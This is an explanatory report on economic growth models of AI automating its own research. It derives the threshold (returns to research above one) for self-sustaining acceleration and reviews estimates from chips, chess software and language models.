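# When AI Improves AI Research: Growth Models and the Threshold for Self-Sustaining Acceleration

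## How economists explain technical progress, and what AI could change

Economists use growth models, which are small sets of equations, to explain why technology improves and how fast. The models link the pace of progress to researchers, their equipment and the knowledge they start from. In the past decade, economists and AI researchers have applied these models to artificial intelligence, because AI systems have begun to help with the research that produces better ones. Ord (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI has already found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, run experiments to improve other AI systems, and written part of the code for its own successors. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for the economics site VoxEU, report that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models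 to develop the next ones.

Suppose a new model lets every AI researcher do twice as much work. That could be a one-off gain, like that from a faster computer. Progress would speed up for a while, then settle back to its earlier pace as the easier problems ran out. Or the extra research could produce a better model, which would make researchers more productive again, by enough to keep the pace rising without further outside help. The two cases look the same in the first year, but anyone who sets a laboratory's research budget or advises a minister has to judge which is under way. The difference depends on how strongly research responds to what earlier research has achieved, which economists were debating long before AI did any research.

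### Ideas and goods

Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates this by comparing computers with a spreadsheet program. Making a million workers more productive with better computers takes a million computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be written only once for a million people to use it at the same time.

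Nonrivalry produces increasing returns. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) illustrates this with a maker of hard disks. The firm uses 10,000 hours of engineering time to design a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. A second identical factory with another 100 workers doubles the amount of storage the firm makes, without any more design work. If the firm also doubles the design work to 20,000 hours and gets a 30-megabyte drive out of it, it has doubled all its inputs and tripled its original output of storage.

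Romer distinguished designs from skills. A skill such as the ability to add is tied to one human body, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A trained AI model has features of both. Its skill is stored in a file that can be copied at almost no cost, but each running copy occupies chips that nobody else can use at the same time. A better training method is fully a design in Romer's sense, because every laboratory that knows it can apply it to all of its chips at once.

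### A fixed research staff: Romer and Jones

Since ideas come from research, a theory of growth needs an equation for how fast research turns them out. Economists call it the ideas production function. Write A for the level of technology. (In models of AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same result takes half the computing.) Write R for research effort, which in the early models is just the number of researchers, and put a dot over a letter for its change per year. Romer's version is then

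$$\dot{A} = \delta R A$$

where δ is a constant for how productive a researcher is. Divide both sides by A, and the growth rate of technology is δR. A research staff of fixed size therefore delivers the same percentage improvement every year, for ever. Today's engineer need be no better educated than one of a century ago. The difference is that today's engineer starts from a hundred more years of solved problems, and Romer took the benefit to be exactly proportional to the stock of knowledge.

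Unbounded growth in the model depends on that proportionality, and Romer acknowledged that it was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He assumed proportionality partly for convenience, and he also saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

One implication caused trouble. If the growth rate is δR, then twice as many researchers means twice the growth rate, permanently. The number of researchers in the industrialized economies rose steeply over the twentieth century, and growth rates did not rise with it. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, made this the case against Romer's equation and proposed a modified one, the basis of what economists now call semi-endogenous growth theory:

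$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent λ measures how much parallel research adds after accounting for duplicated work. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them work on the same problems. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Setting λ = 1 and β = 0 gives Romer's equation. When β is between zero and one, past discoveries make absolute gains easier, but each further one percent improvement takes more work than the last. When β is above one, absolute gains of a fixed size also get harder.

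Steady growth now requires a growing research effort. The right-hand side stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. If research effort grows at the rate g_R and technology at the rate g_A, the condition is λg_R = βg_A, or

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_R$$

This is the balanced growth path, on which every quantity grows at a constant rate. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r, and is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

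*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an r of about 0.32 for the United States economy as a whole, based on earlier measurements of how far research productivity has fallen. When research effort grows at 4 percent a year, productivity grows at 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 percent. At these rates, effort doubles roughly every 18 years and productivity roughly every 54.

The same numbers imply that if the research staff stops growing, productivity keeps rising, but more and more slowly. With λ = 1, which makes β about 3.1, productivity growth falls from 1.3 percent a year to half that rate after 25 years and a quarter of it after 75.

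Suppose the staff keeps growing at 4 percent and a new tool doubles what each researcher gets done. Productivity growth jumps from 1.3 to 2.6 percent, falls to 1.7 percent after 17 years, and keeps drifting back toward 1.3. Technology remains about 25 percent above the level it would otherwise have reached. Under Romer's equation, the tool would have doubled the growth rate permanently. Here, the laboratory's one-off gain can be large and can speed up growth for decades, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

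In the 2021 review, Jones considers whether better researchers could substitute for more researchers, and mostly rejects the idea for humans. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years of schooling raise productivity a good deal, but the next generation also gets twenty years and ends up at the same level. For quality to grow exponentially, a child whose parents have twice the skill would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for that. AI researchers, by contrast, could in principle improve with every generation of models, because their quality depends on the state of AI research.

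In Jones's theory, only population growth can keep research effort growing indefinitely. This claim is about the very long run, but by Jones's accounting, population growth explains only around 20 percent of American economic growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, a better allocation of people and resources, and a rising share of the world's workforce in research. None of these can rise forever, and Jones warns that growth at the frontier could slow markedly once they stop.

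### When more output meant more people

In a modern economy, better technology raises output, but higher output no longer increases the population, so it does not enlarge the pool from which researchers come. For most of history, it did. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, models this earlier feedback from technology to research by combining two familiar ideas. The first, from Malthus, is that technology limits population, so when a new crop or tool raises the food supply, the population grows until income per head returns to its previous level. The second is that a larger population has more potential inventors, and since ideas are nonrival, everyone benefits from what any of them discovers.

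In the simplest version, technology grows at a rate proportional to the population N. If land's share in production is s, an improvement of one percent in technology supports 1/s percent more people, which is 3 percent when land's share is a third. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{\dot{N}}{N} = \frac{\delta}{s}\, N$$

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so growth speeds up as it goes.

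Kremer's estimates fit this surprisingly well. A million years ago, there were 125,000 people, and the population grew by about 0.0003 percent a year. In 10,000 BC there were 4 million, growing at 0.0045 percent. The growth rate reached 0.06 percent in the year 1, with 170 million people, and 0.58 percent in 1800, with 900 million. By 1960 there were 3 billion, growing at 2 percent. In a regression over the whole period, population size accounts for about nine-tenths of the variation in the growth rate. The figures before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that researchers still disagree about how reliable the ancient data are and how closely accelerating models fit them. Kremer also has evidence that does not depend on how the growth rate changed over time. Among societies with no possibility of technological contact, those that started with larger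 populations had faster technological change.

Romer's proportionality is not needed for any of this. Kremer put Jones's more general equation into the model, and population growth then varies with N raised to the power λ − sβ. With λ = 1, β = 1 and a land share of one third, the exponent is two thirds, so growth still accelerates, a little less sharply. A closed loop can absorb a fair amount of diminishing returns because every advance also brings more inventors. It cannot absorb any amount. At β = 3 the exponent falls to zero and the acceleration is gone, and Jones puts β for the modern American economy at roughly 3. (If capital enters production too and land's share is only a tenth, β would have to reach 10.)

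Kremer's fit of the two exponents gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so r equals 2, about six times the figure that Erdil and Besiroglu use. The gap arises largely because the two calculations measure different inputs. Kremer compared productivity growth of 2 percent a year with population growth of 1 percent, while the lower figure comes from measures of research effort, which has grown much faster than population. Any estimate of r therefore applies only to a particular definition of R, and this will also be true of estimates for AI.

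In Kremer's account, the acceleration ended because technology came to advance faster than population could grow. Income per head then rose, and at high incomes people have fewer children, plausibly because their time is worth more and they get more education. World population growth in Kremer's table peaks in the 1960s and is lower in each of the following decades.

AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas, because firms can buy chips to run AI workers, even though they cannot buy a larger population. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that once output can buy labour, the increasing returns of the distant past come back, because more output pays for more workers, who find more ideas, which raise output further. They reach this conclusion with r at only 0.32, so it does not depend on an optimistic assumption about research. It does require AI that can replace human workers across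 most or all tasks, which is a much stronger condition than AI that assists them. Within AI research the loop can be even shorter, since a more efficient algorithm lets a laboratory do more research with the chips it already owns.

### Exponential growth, slower and faster

A closed loop does not have to accelerate. To separate the cases, Ord starts from the simplest equation in which the pace of progress depends on the level already reached:

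$$\dot{A} = b A^{m}$$

Here b is a positive constant and m is the key exponent. The growth rate, which is the change in A divided by A, equals bA^(m−1).

With m below one, the growth rate falls as A rises, and growth is slower than exponential. Jones's equation with a fixed research staff belongs here, with m = 1 − β. With m equal to one, the growth rate is constant, which is what exponential growth means. With m above one, the growth rate climbs as A climbs, so growth is faster than exponential, and A reaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. (Ord also shows that equations of a different form can give growth faster than exponential with no singularity.)

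The table starts all three cases at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10 percent a year.

| Years from the start | m = 0.5, slower than exponential | m = 1, exponential | m = 2, faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | none (singularity at year 10) |

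The columns are within about 3 percent of each other after two years, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide, but they differ greatly after nine. Because observing the level of AI for a short time is a poor way to tell which case applies, it helps to estimate the exponent from its parts.

The time until the singularity is 1/[(m − 1)g], where g is the initial growth rate. If growth starts at 10 percent a year, that is ten years when m = 2 and a hundred years when m = 1.1. An exponent only slightly above one is therefore formally explosive but may make little practical difference within a lifetime. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about their own model, in which, near the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge.

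Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates increase without bound but are finite at every moment. In Type II, growth reaches infinity in finite time. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, also find models in the literature where AI lowers the growth rate, and others where it permanently raises the rate to a new constant level, much as the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to somewhat over 2 percent a year.

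Few people who work with singular models expect any quantity to become infinite. Ord treats the singularity as physicists do, as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that date. World population is the best worked example. As Kremer recounts, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to world population in 1960 and concluded, presumably in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Using data up to 2023, Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, found that population did follow such a curve from about 1700, with a singularity due in 2030. Population departed from this curve in the twenty-first century and is now projected to peak. The curve still described three centuries of growth well, and dismissing it because infinity is impossible would have meant missing the acceleration.

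### Good's claim and the objection to it

The best-known argument that AI would set off such an acceleration contains no equations. In an early version, the mathematician I. J. Good (1962) suggested that if people built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build the equal of a human baby for much more money, and then the equal of a baby Newton for only a little more. He added that if they taught that machine how it works and asked it to design a larger and more economical one, science would develop explosively.

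The version people quote comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In a longer extract in *Technological Singularity*, Good also forecasts that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, and says it would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

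Good's argument establishes that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how much work it takes. Suppose the first machine designs a successor twice as capable, the successor manages an improvement of 50 percent, the next one 25 percent, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one and the series never ends, yet no machine is ever five times as capable as the first. Returns that diminish this quickly stop the explosion without contradicting any of Good's premises.

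Good's defenders can reply that although ideas may get harder to find, each new machine is better at finding them. The result then depends on whether the difficulty or the machines' ability grows faster. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, identified this as the key issue and named it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning what a system gains when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. Following Aghion and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues express the issue with a single exponent. Growth in the machine's capability decays toward zero if returns are decreasing, while capability diverges in finite time if they are increasing. On this reading, Good's conclusion is conditional, and Davidson and colleagues call it "a question of parameters".

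Good wrote about machines that become more intelligent. Ord points out that much of the recent work putting Good's argument into growth equations instead lets A stand for how efficiently AI uses computing, because efficiency is far easier to measure. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers of the same ability, so these equations describe something closer to an explosion in the quantity of research labour. Ord regards them as something of a lower bound, since a laboratory could also direct its AI researchers to make cleverer successors, and considers the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion an important gap.

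## Writing the feedback into the equation and finding the threshold

The efficiency version of Good's argument is easier to turn into an equation. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI algorithms while the laboratory's stock of chips stays fixed. Then the only feedback left is the software-only loop, in which better algorithms lead to more research.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses a small example to show what makes such a loop accelerate. A system has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests 2 of them, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. Once the inputs have doubled to 400, 1 percent growth takes 4 units, so output has to be 40 if the system still reinvests a tenth of it. Growth slows to 0.75 percent if output has risen only to 30, and speeds up to 1.25 percent if it has risen to 50. Growth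 therefore accelerates only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

In research, the input is cumulative effort and the output is the level of technology, so this condition is that r is above one. Jones's equation gives the same threshold and also shows how quickly progress speeds up above it or fades below it.

### Replacing researchers with chips

Write K for inference compute, meaning the chips that run AI researchers. The number of AI researchers they can run is proportional to algorithmic efficiency A, so research effort is

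$$R = K A$$

Ord takes this step, as does Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the research group's work on software progress. Jones's equation, with both sides multiplied by A, is Ȧ = δR^λ A^(1−β). Putting KA in place of R gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta (KA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta K^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Since the stock of chips is fixed, δK^λ is a constant, and this is the equation Ȧ = bA^m with m = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when m is above one. That requires λ to exceed β, which is the same as

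$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

Each doubling of efficiency A now makes the next one percent improvement 2^β times as hard to find, but it also lets the AI workforce get 2^λ times as much done. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

Ord's paper uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while in this report r always means λ/β. Both rise above 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5.

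When λ = 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. This factor is 0.89 at r = 1.2 and 1.19 at r = 0.8. The table gives the total time needed if the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings of A | Years at r = 0.8 | Years at r = 1 | Years at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
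| 5 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 24.6 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 164 | 20.0 | 8.3 |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 9.2 years, when the model reaches a singularity. At r = 0.8, progress never stops, but the twentieth doubling alone takes about 27 years. If r stays the same, more duplication between researchers slows the acceleration but doesn't move the threshold. With λ = 0.5 and r still at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the singularity comes after nearly 18 years.

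AI does all of the research in every column of the table, including the one where progress fades, so full automation is not sufficient for acceleration, although people often assume it is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say Good made this mistake when he wrote "unquestionably", and note that some recent definitions of recursive self-improvement refer only to how much of the work AI does. They prefer to ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in people, chips or other outside inputs, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own.

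### How this departs from conventional growth theory

In Jones's theory, research labour comes from outside the equation, so better technology does not add to it. In the software-only loop, the technology itself produces research labour.

This changes what acceleration requires. With a fixed human staff, the exponent on A is 1 − β, so growth accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Cunningham and colleagues report strong evidence against this from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that past progress does not make further progress easy enough to sustain an acceleration with a fixed staff. Once AI supplies the labour, β only has to be smaller than λ, so growth can accelerate even if ideas are getting harder to find, as long as they don't get harder too quickly.

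Automation also makes a large difference below the threshold. Suppose r is under one and the stock of chips grows at a steady rate g_K. Research effort then grows at g_K + g_A, because both more chips and better algorithms add AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's condition for balanced growth, g_A = r g_R, gives

$$g_A = \frac{r}{1-r}\, g_K$$

If r is 0.8 and the supply of chips grows at 10 percent a year, efficiency grows at 40 percent a year. With a human staff growing at the same 10 percent, efficiency would grow at 8 percent. The feedback makes long-run growth five times faster, but that growth would still fade if the supply of chips stopped growing. In Jones's theory, long-run growth depends on population growth in the same way.

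In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that once AI can do the research, software progress alone might be enough for an acceleration. A software loop has a practical advantage over a hardware one because a better algorithm can be used without first building a factory. Whether software is enough depends on r. After allowing for the limited supply of computing for experiments, Eth and Davidson consider anything from 0.5 to 2 reasonable. With λ = 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last if r is 0.5, and about 0.7 times as long if r is 2. In their 2025 note, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone would sustain an acceleration at roughly 50 percent, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

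This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it falls well short of a prediction. Epoch AI points out that the equation treats research as thinking alone, whereas researchers also run experiments, which better software may not make much cheaper. If so, the simple model overstates the case. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree because they lack strong evidence, since earlier studies relied on flawed data and models.

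### When there is more than one loop

The substitution R = KA treats better algorithms as a way to run more copies of the same AI, but much algorithmic progress reduces the cost of training instead. Cunningham and colleagues measure A by this reduction, and mention that the time needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A laboratory can use such savings to train a more capable model on the same chips. The effect on research then depends on how much more capable the model becomes and how much the extra capability helps.

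Cunningham and colleagues have a general rule for such cases. It starts with a diagram in which an arrow runs from each quantity to everything it directly affects. Each arrow is labeled with an elasticity, the percentage change in the affected quantity caused by a one percent change in the quantity affecting it. Multiplying the elasticities along each path from the level of efficiency A to the yearly improvement Ȧ, then adding the products, gives the feedback strength. The threshold is a feedback strength of one.

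The threshold is one because the growth rate is Ȧ/A, which rises only if a one percent increase in A raises Ȧ, the yearly improvement, by more than one percent.

Their basic model of AI research has two paths. Efficiency affects its own improvement directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. It also raises capability C, which helps with research. Progress accelerates by itself if

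$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{C,A}\;\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C} > 1$$

where ε with the subscript C,A, for example, is the percentage rise in capability caused by a one percent rise in efficiency.

As an invented example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a one percent rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 percent, and a one percent rise in capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.6 percent. The second path then contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the total is 0.88, so progress fades. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.6 rises to 0.8, the second path contributes 0.64 and the total is 1.04, which is enough for acceleration, although neither path reaches one by itself.

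The software-only loop is a special case. The direct effect there is 1 − β and the path through AI labour is worth λ, so the total is 1 + λ − β, as before. In the wider model, research effort may respond to efficiency by more or less than one for one, and the condition becomes

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The last two terms together give the percentage rise in research effort from a one percent rise in efficiency. If that is half a percent, perhaps because AI does only part of the work, r has to exceed 2. If it is 1.5 percent, because a more capable model is worth more to a laboratory than extra copies of the old one, an r of 0.67 is enough. A laboratory with many human researchers could therefore cross the threshold without full automation if r were high and each improvement in AI added enough to their work.

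Only the capability that helps with algorithm research enters this condition. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from the broad capability that matters for the rest of the economy, and show that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capability did not. That could happen if AI overtook people at optimizing algorithms, where results are easy to check, but had too little data to do the same in messier kinds of work. A test of the threshold based on AI's commercial usefulness would then measure broad capability instead of the capability that enters the condition.

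The simple sum works when only one technology is improving. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for several linked technologies, with output paying for further research.

### Speed and the threshold

Rapid progress does not by itself show that AI has crossed the threshold. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) distinguishes rapid progress from crossing the threshold by measuring whether a small gain in research capability leads to a larger or a smaller gain in the next round of development. This measure is similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect.

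Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on a ratio. The numerator is the recursive gain, meaning how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, multiplied by the fraction of this gain that survives evaluation, training and deployment. The denominator is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from round to round when the ratio is above one and die away when it is below one.

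Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen. In the software-only loop, the gain on this scale is λ and the rising difficulty is β, so Burtsev's ratio equals r if none of the gain is lost. If r is 1.2 but only four fifths of the potential gain reaches the next model, the ratio is 0.96 and progress fades. The AI's autonomy does not determine this surviving fraction. People can stay closely involved without lowering it much, as long as they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently, while a highly autonomous system can have a low fraction because its results fail evaluation.

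Adding money, computing or human effort does not change the ratio. Extra resources bring the next improvement sooner, but they also bring the harder problems sooner, and the two effects scale together. The equation for the software-only loop has the same property, since K appears only in the constant at the front. With λ = 1, doubling the stock of chips halves all the times in the table above. At r = 0.8, the twentieth doubling arrives after 82 years instead of 164, but each doubling still takes 1.19 times as long as the one before.

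Early speed and an early lead can both be misleading signs of self-sustaining progress. Suppose one laboratory has r = 1.2 and takes a year to complete its first doubling. A second has r = 0.8 and four times as many chips as in the table, so its first doubling takes three months. The second laboratory reaches five doublings in under two years, while the first needs four years. The second is still about six weeks ahead at the tenth doubling, after a little over six years. The first then overtakes it and completes its twentieth doubling before year nine, while the second gets there in year 41. The second laboratory improves faster for nearly three years and stays ahead for more than six, although only the first has self-sustaining progress.

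Burtsev therefore holds that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the threshold has been crossed, and that the slope of a benchmark score cannot show whether it has. Researchers would have to estimate the gain and the rising difficulty separately, over successive rounds of development.

Speed and threshold are probably harder to separate in a laboratory than in the model. Burtsev allows that the surviving fraction can depend on scale, since human review or experimental capacity may run short as AI produces more ideas. Extra computing that relieved such a shortage would raise the ratio itself. If a laboratory buys more chips because its AI has improved, it also adds another feedback loop, which needs its own term in the sum.

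Burtsev's ratio can also differ between a single laboratory and the whole industry. Suppose an industry has two laboratories, each with a ratio of 0.7 on its own, so that progress in either would fade without the other. Each also learns from the other through publications, shared software or staff who move, which adds 0.4 in each direction and brings the ratio for the pair to 1.1. In each laboratory's own data, the feedback would seem too weak to sustain itself, even though the industry as a whole is above the threshold.

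### Earlier versions of the idea

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) modeled a loop of this kind that runs through the price of computing instead of through algorithms. In the model, a fixed yearly budget buys artificial computer scientists, and the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Human scientists alone would double computing power per dollar every four years.

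With a budget that could buy the equivalent of the whole human research community in a year at starting prices, Solomonoff's equations reach infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Any positive budget is eventually enough, but this result depends on leaving out β. Solomonoff assumed, as Romer later did, that a research community of a given size would deliver the same percentage improvement forever. If ideas get harder to find and β is above one, no budget is large enough to reach infinity.

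Like Ord, Solomonoff treated the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down. His critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

Yudkowsky later illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce. While k was below one, the neutron level rose and then leveled off each time the team pulled the control rod out a little further. Once k reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

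The comparison is inexact because a value of k just above one gives exponential growth in neutrons, whereas in the growth models exponential growth is the borderline case and a feedback strength above one gives faster-than-exponential growth. Yudkowsky also cautioned that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he did not intend to argue by analogy. The story is more useful for showing how Fermi knew what would happen. He understood the atoms well enough to work out k from its parts, and he calculated in advance that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Someone who had only extended the graph of past neutron levels would have missed the change. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone understood cognitive algorithms well enough to make a comparable calculation for AI.

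### Crossing the threshold for a while

In the table above, r stays constant as A rises, but real elasticities can change, so a laboratory can pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it likely.

A spurt of progress could end if AI improves only some of the algorithms a laboratory needs. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half of the computing, and AI makes the second ten times as efficient. The total computing needed falls by 45 percent, so overall efficiency rises by 82 percent. Another tenfold improvement in the second process adds only 9 percent, and further work on it can never quite double the original efficiency. The spurt ends unless AI also starts to improve the first process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a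 finished model run faster, and less with the design of new architectures.

A natural limit on how much an algorithm can improve has much the same effect. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half of the chip's maximum performance, it can at most double its performance.

Burtsev models the exhaustion of a whole line of research on a scale from 0, the starting point, to 1, the limit of current methods. In his reference case, the difficulty term is 2 at the start, 4 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.8. With a constant gain of 5, the ratio of gain to difficulty starts at 2.5, falls to one at 0.6 and stays below one after that. Gains would therefore reinforce one another for more than half of the distance, and an observer at 0.3 would see nothing in the past record to suggest that this would stop. A major scientific advance could raise the limit or the gain, so the end of one such period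 would not rule out another.

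## Estimating how fast the returns to research fall

In the simplest version of the software-only loop, progress accelerates if r is above one and fades if r is below one. Researchers can't observe r directly, so they infer it from historical data by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. For AI software, most estimates are fairly close to one, some above and some below, so a modest measurement error can move an estimate across the threshold.

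### Dividing one growth rate by another

On Jones's balanced growth path, technology grows r times as fast as research effort, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives r:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

The two growth rates don't reveal λ and β separately, but the threshold depends only on the ratio. The method does require steady progress. Away from the balanced growth path, the growth rate of technology itself changes by

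$$\frac{\dot{g}_A}{g_A} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

If progress is speeding up, the right-hand side is positive and the true r is higher than the ratio of growth rates, while r is lower than the ratio if progress is slowing down.

Computer chips make a good worked example because they have a long record of both progress and research spending. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density about every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 2017 working-paper version puts growth in the number of transistors on a chip at 35 percent a year. It measures research effort by adding up the research spending of about 40 chip firms and equipment makers and dividing the total by the wage of a highly skilled worker. This measure grew by 6.8 percent a year between 1971 and 2014. Dividing 35 by 6.8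 gives an r of about 5. Over the whole period, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times.

Bloom and colleagues also provide the r of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, with β at 3.1 (3.4 in the working paper). Each doubling of chip density made the next one percent improvement about 1.15 times as hard to find, while each doubling of productivity in the whole economy would make it more than eight times as hard. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate that each unit of effort delivers, still fell faster in chips than in the economy because chip firms increased their research so quickly.

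The value of r is lower still in agriculture, where the working paper's figures for corn yields imply a range of 0.14 to 0.22. Because r varies so much between technologies, an analyst can't assume that one technology's value holds for another, so researchers have tried to measure r for software.

### Chess programs and other software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) had their best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency gains, counting roughly 99 rating points as a doubling because the program gains about that much from running twice as fast. They measured research effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day on the project's shared testing platform.

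Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, well above the threshold of one. But Erdil and colleagues also fitted the full equation to 255 data points, allowing for random variation and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. This gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. On this estimate, r is probably a little below the threshold, although the threshold is only slightly more than a standard error away.

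The two answers differ because Stockfish was not on a balanced growth path. With the fitted exponents, λg_R − βg_A is about −0.17, so a growth rate of 55 percent would be shrinking by about 17 percent a year. In the long run, the growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Simple division treats the temporary 55 percent as permanent. Most of AI is a young field, so estimates for it could contain the same error if early gains came quickly.

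The fuller method also revealed a weakness in the estimate for the whole economy. When Erdil and colleagues applied it to American data for 1948 to 2014, they got an r of about 0.25, close to the published 0.32, but they couldn't rule out a λ of zero. If λ were zero, extra researchers would make no difference and r would also be zero. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that the 67 years of data carried about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. They conclude that anyone who believes growth in research drove American productivity must have reasons from outside this dataset. For chess they could reject a λ of zero, though less decisively than they would have liked.

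Four other kinds of software had no detailed record, only an average rate of improvement over several years. For each, Erdil and colleagues started with plausible values of r from about 0.03 to 37 and used that single average to narrow the range. They measured effort by counting the authors who had published on each subject.

- In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022. The central estimate of r is 1.44, with a 90 percent interval of 0.82 to 2.42.
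- In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the central estimate is 1.58 and the interval is 0.46 to 3.67.
- In linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under fixed limits, it is 1.08, with an interval of 0.25 to 3.10.
- For programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems, it is 3.54, with an interval of 1.28 to 6.90.

The last estimate is the only one of the four whose interval lies entirely above one, and its data may be the weakest. Its two-year doubling time combines a paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. Erdil and colleagues also warn that all four intervals understate the uncertainty, because one can't tell from a single observation whether the equation fits the field at all.

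### Language models

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimates are above one for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. The 90 percent intervals are wide and overlap a good deal, and the plausible values across the fields lie on both sides of one.

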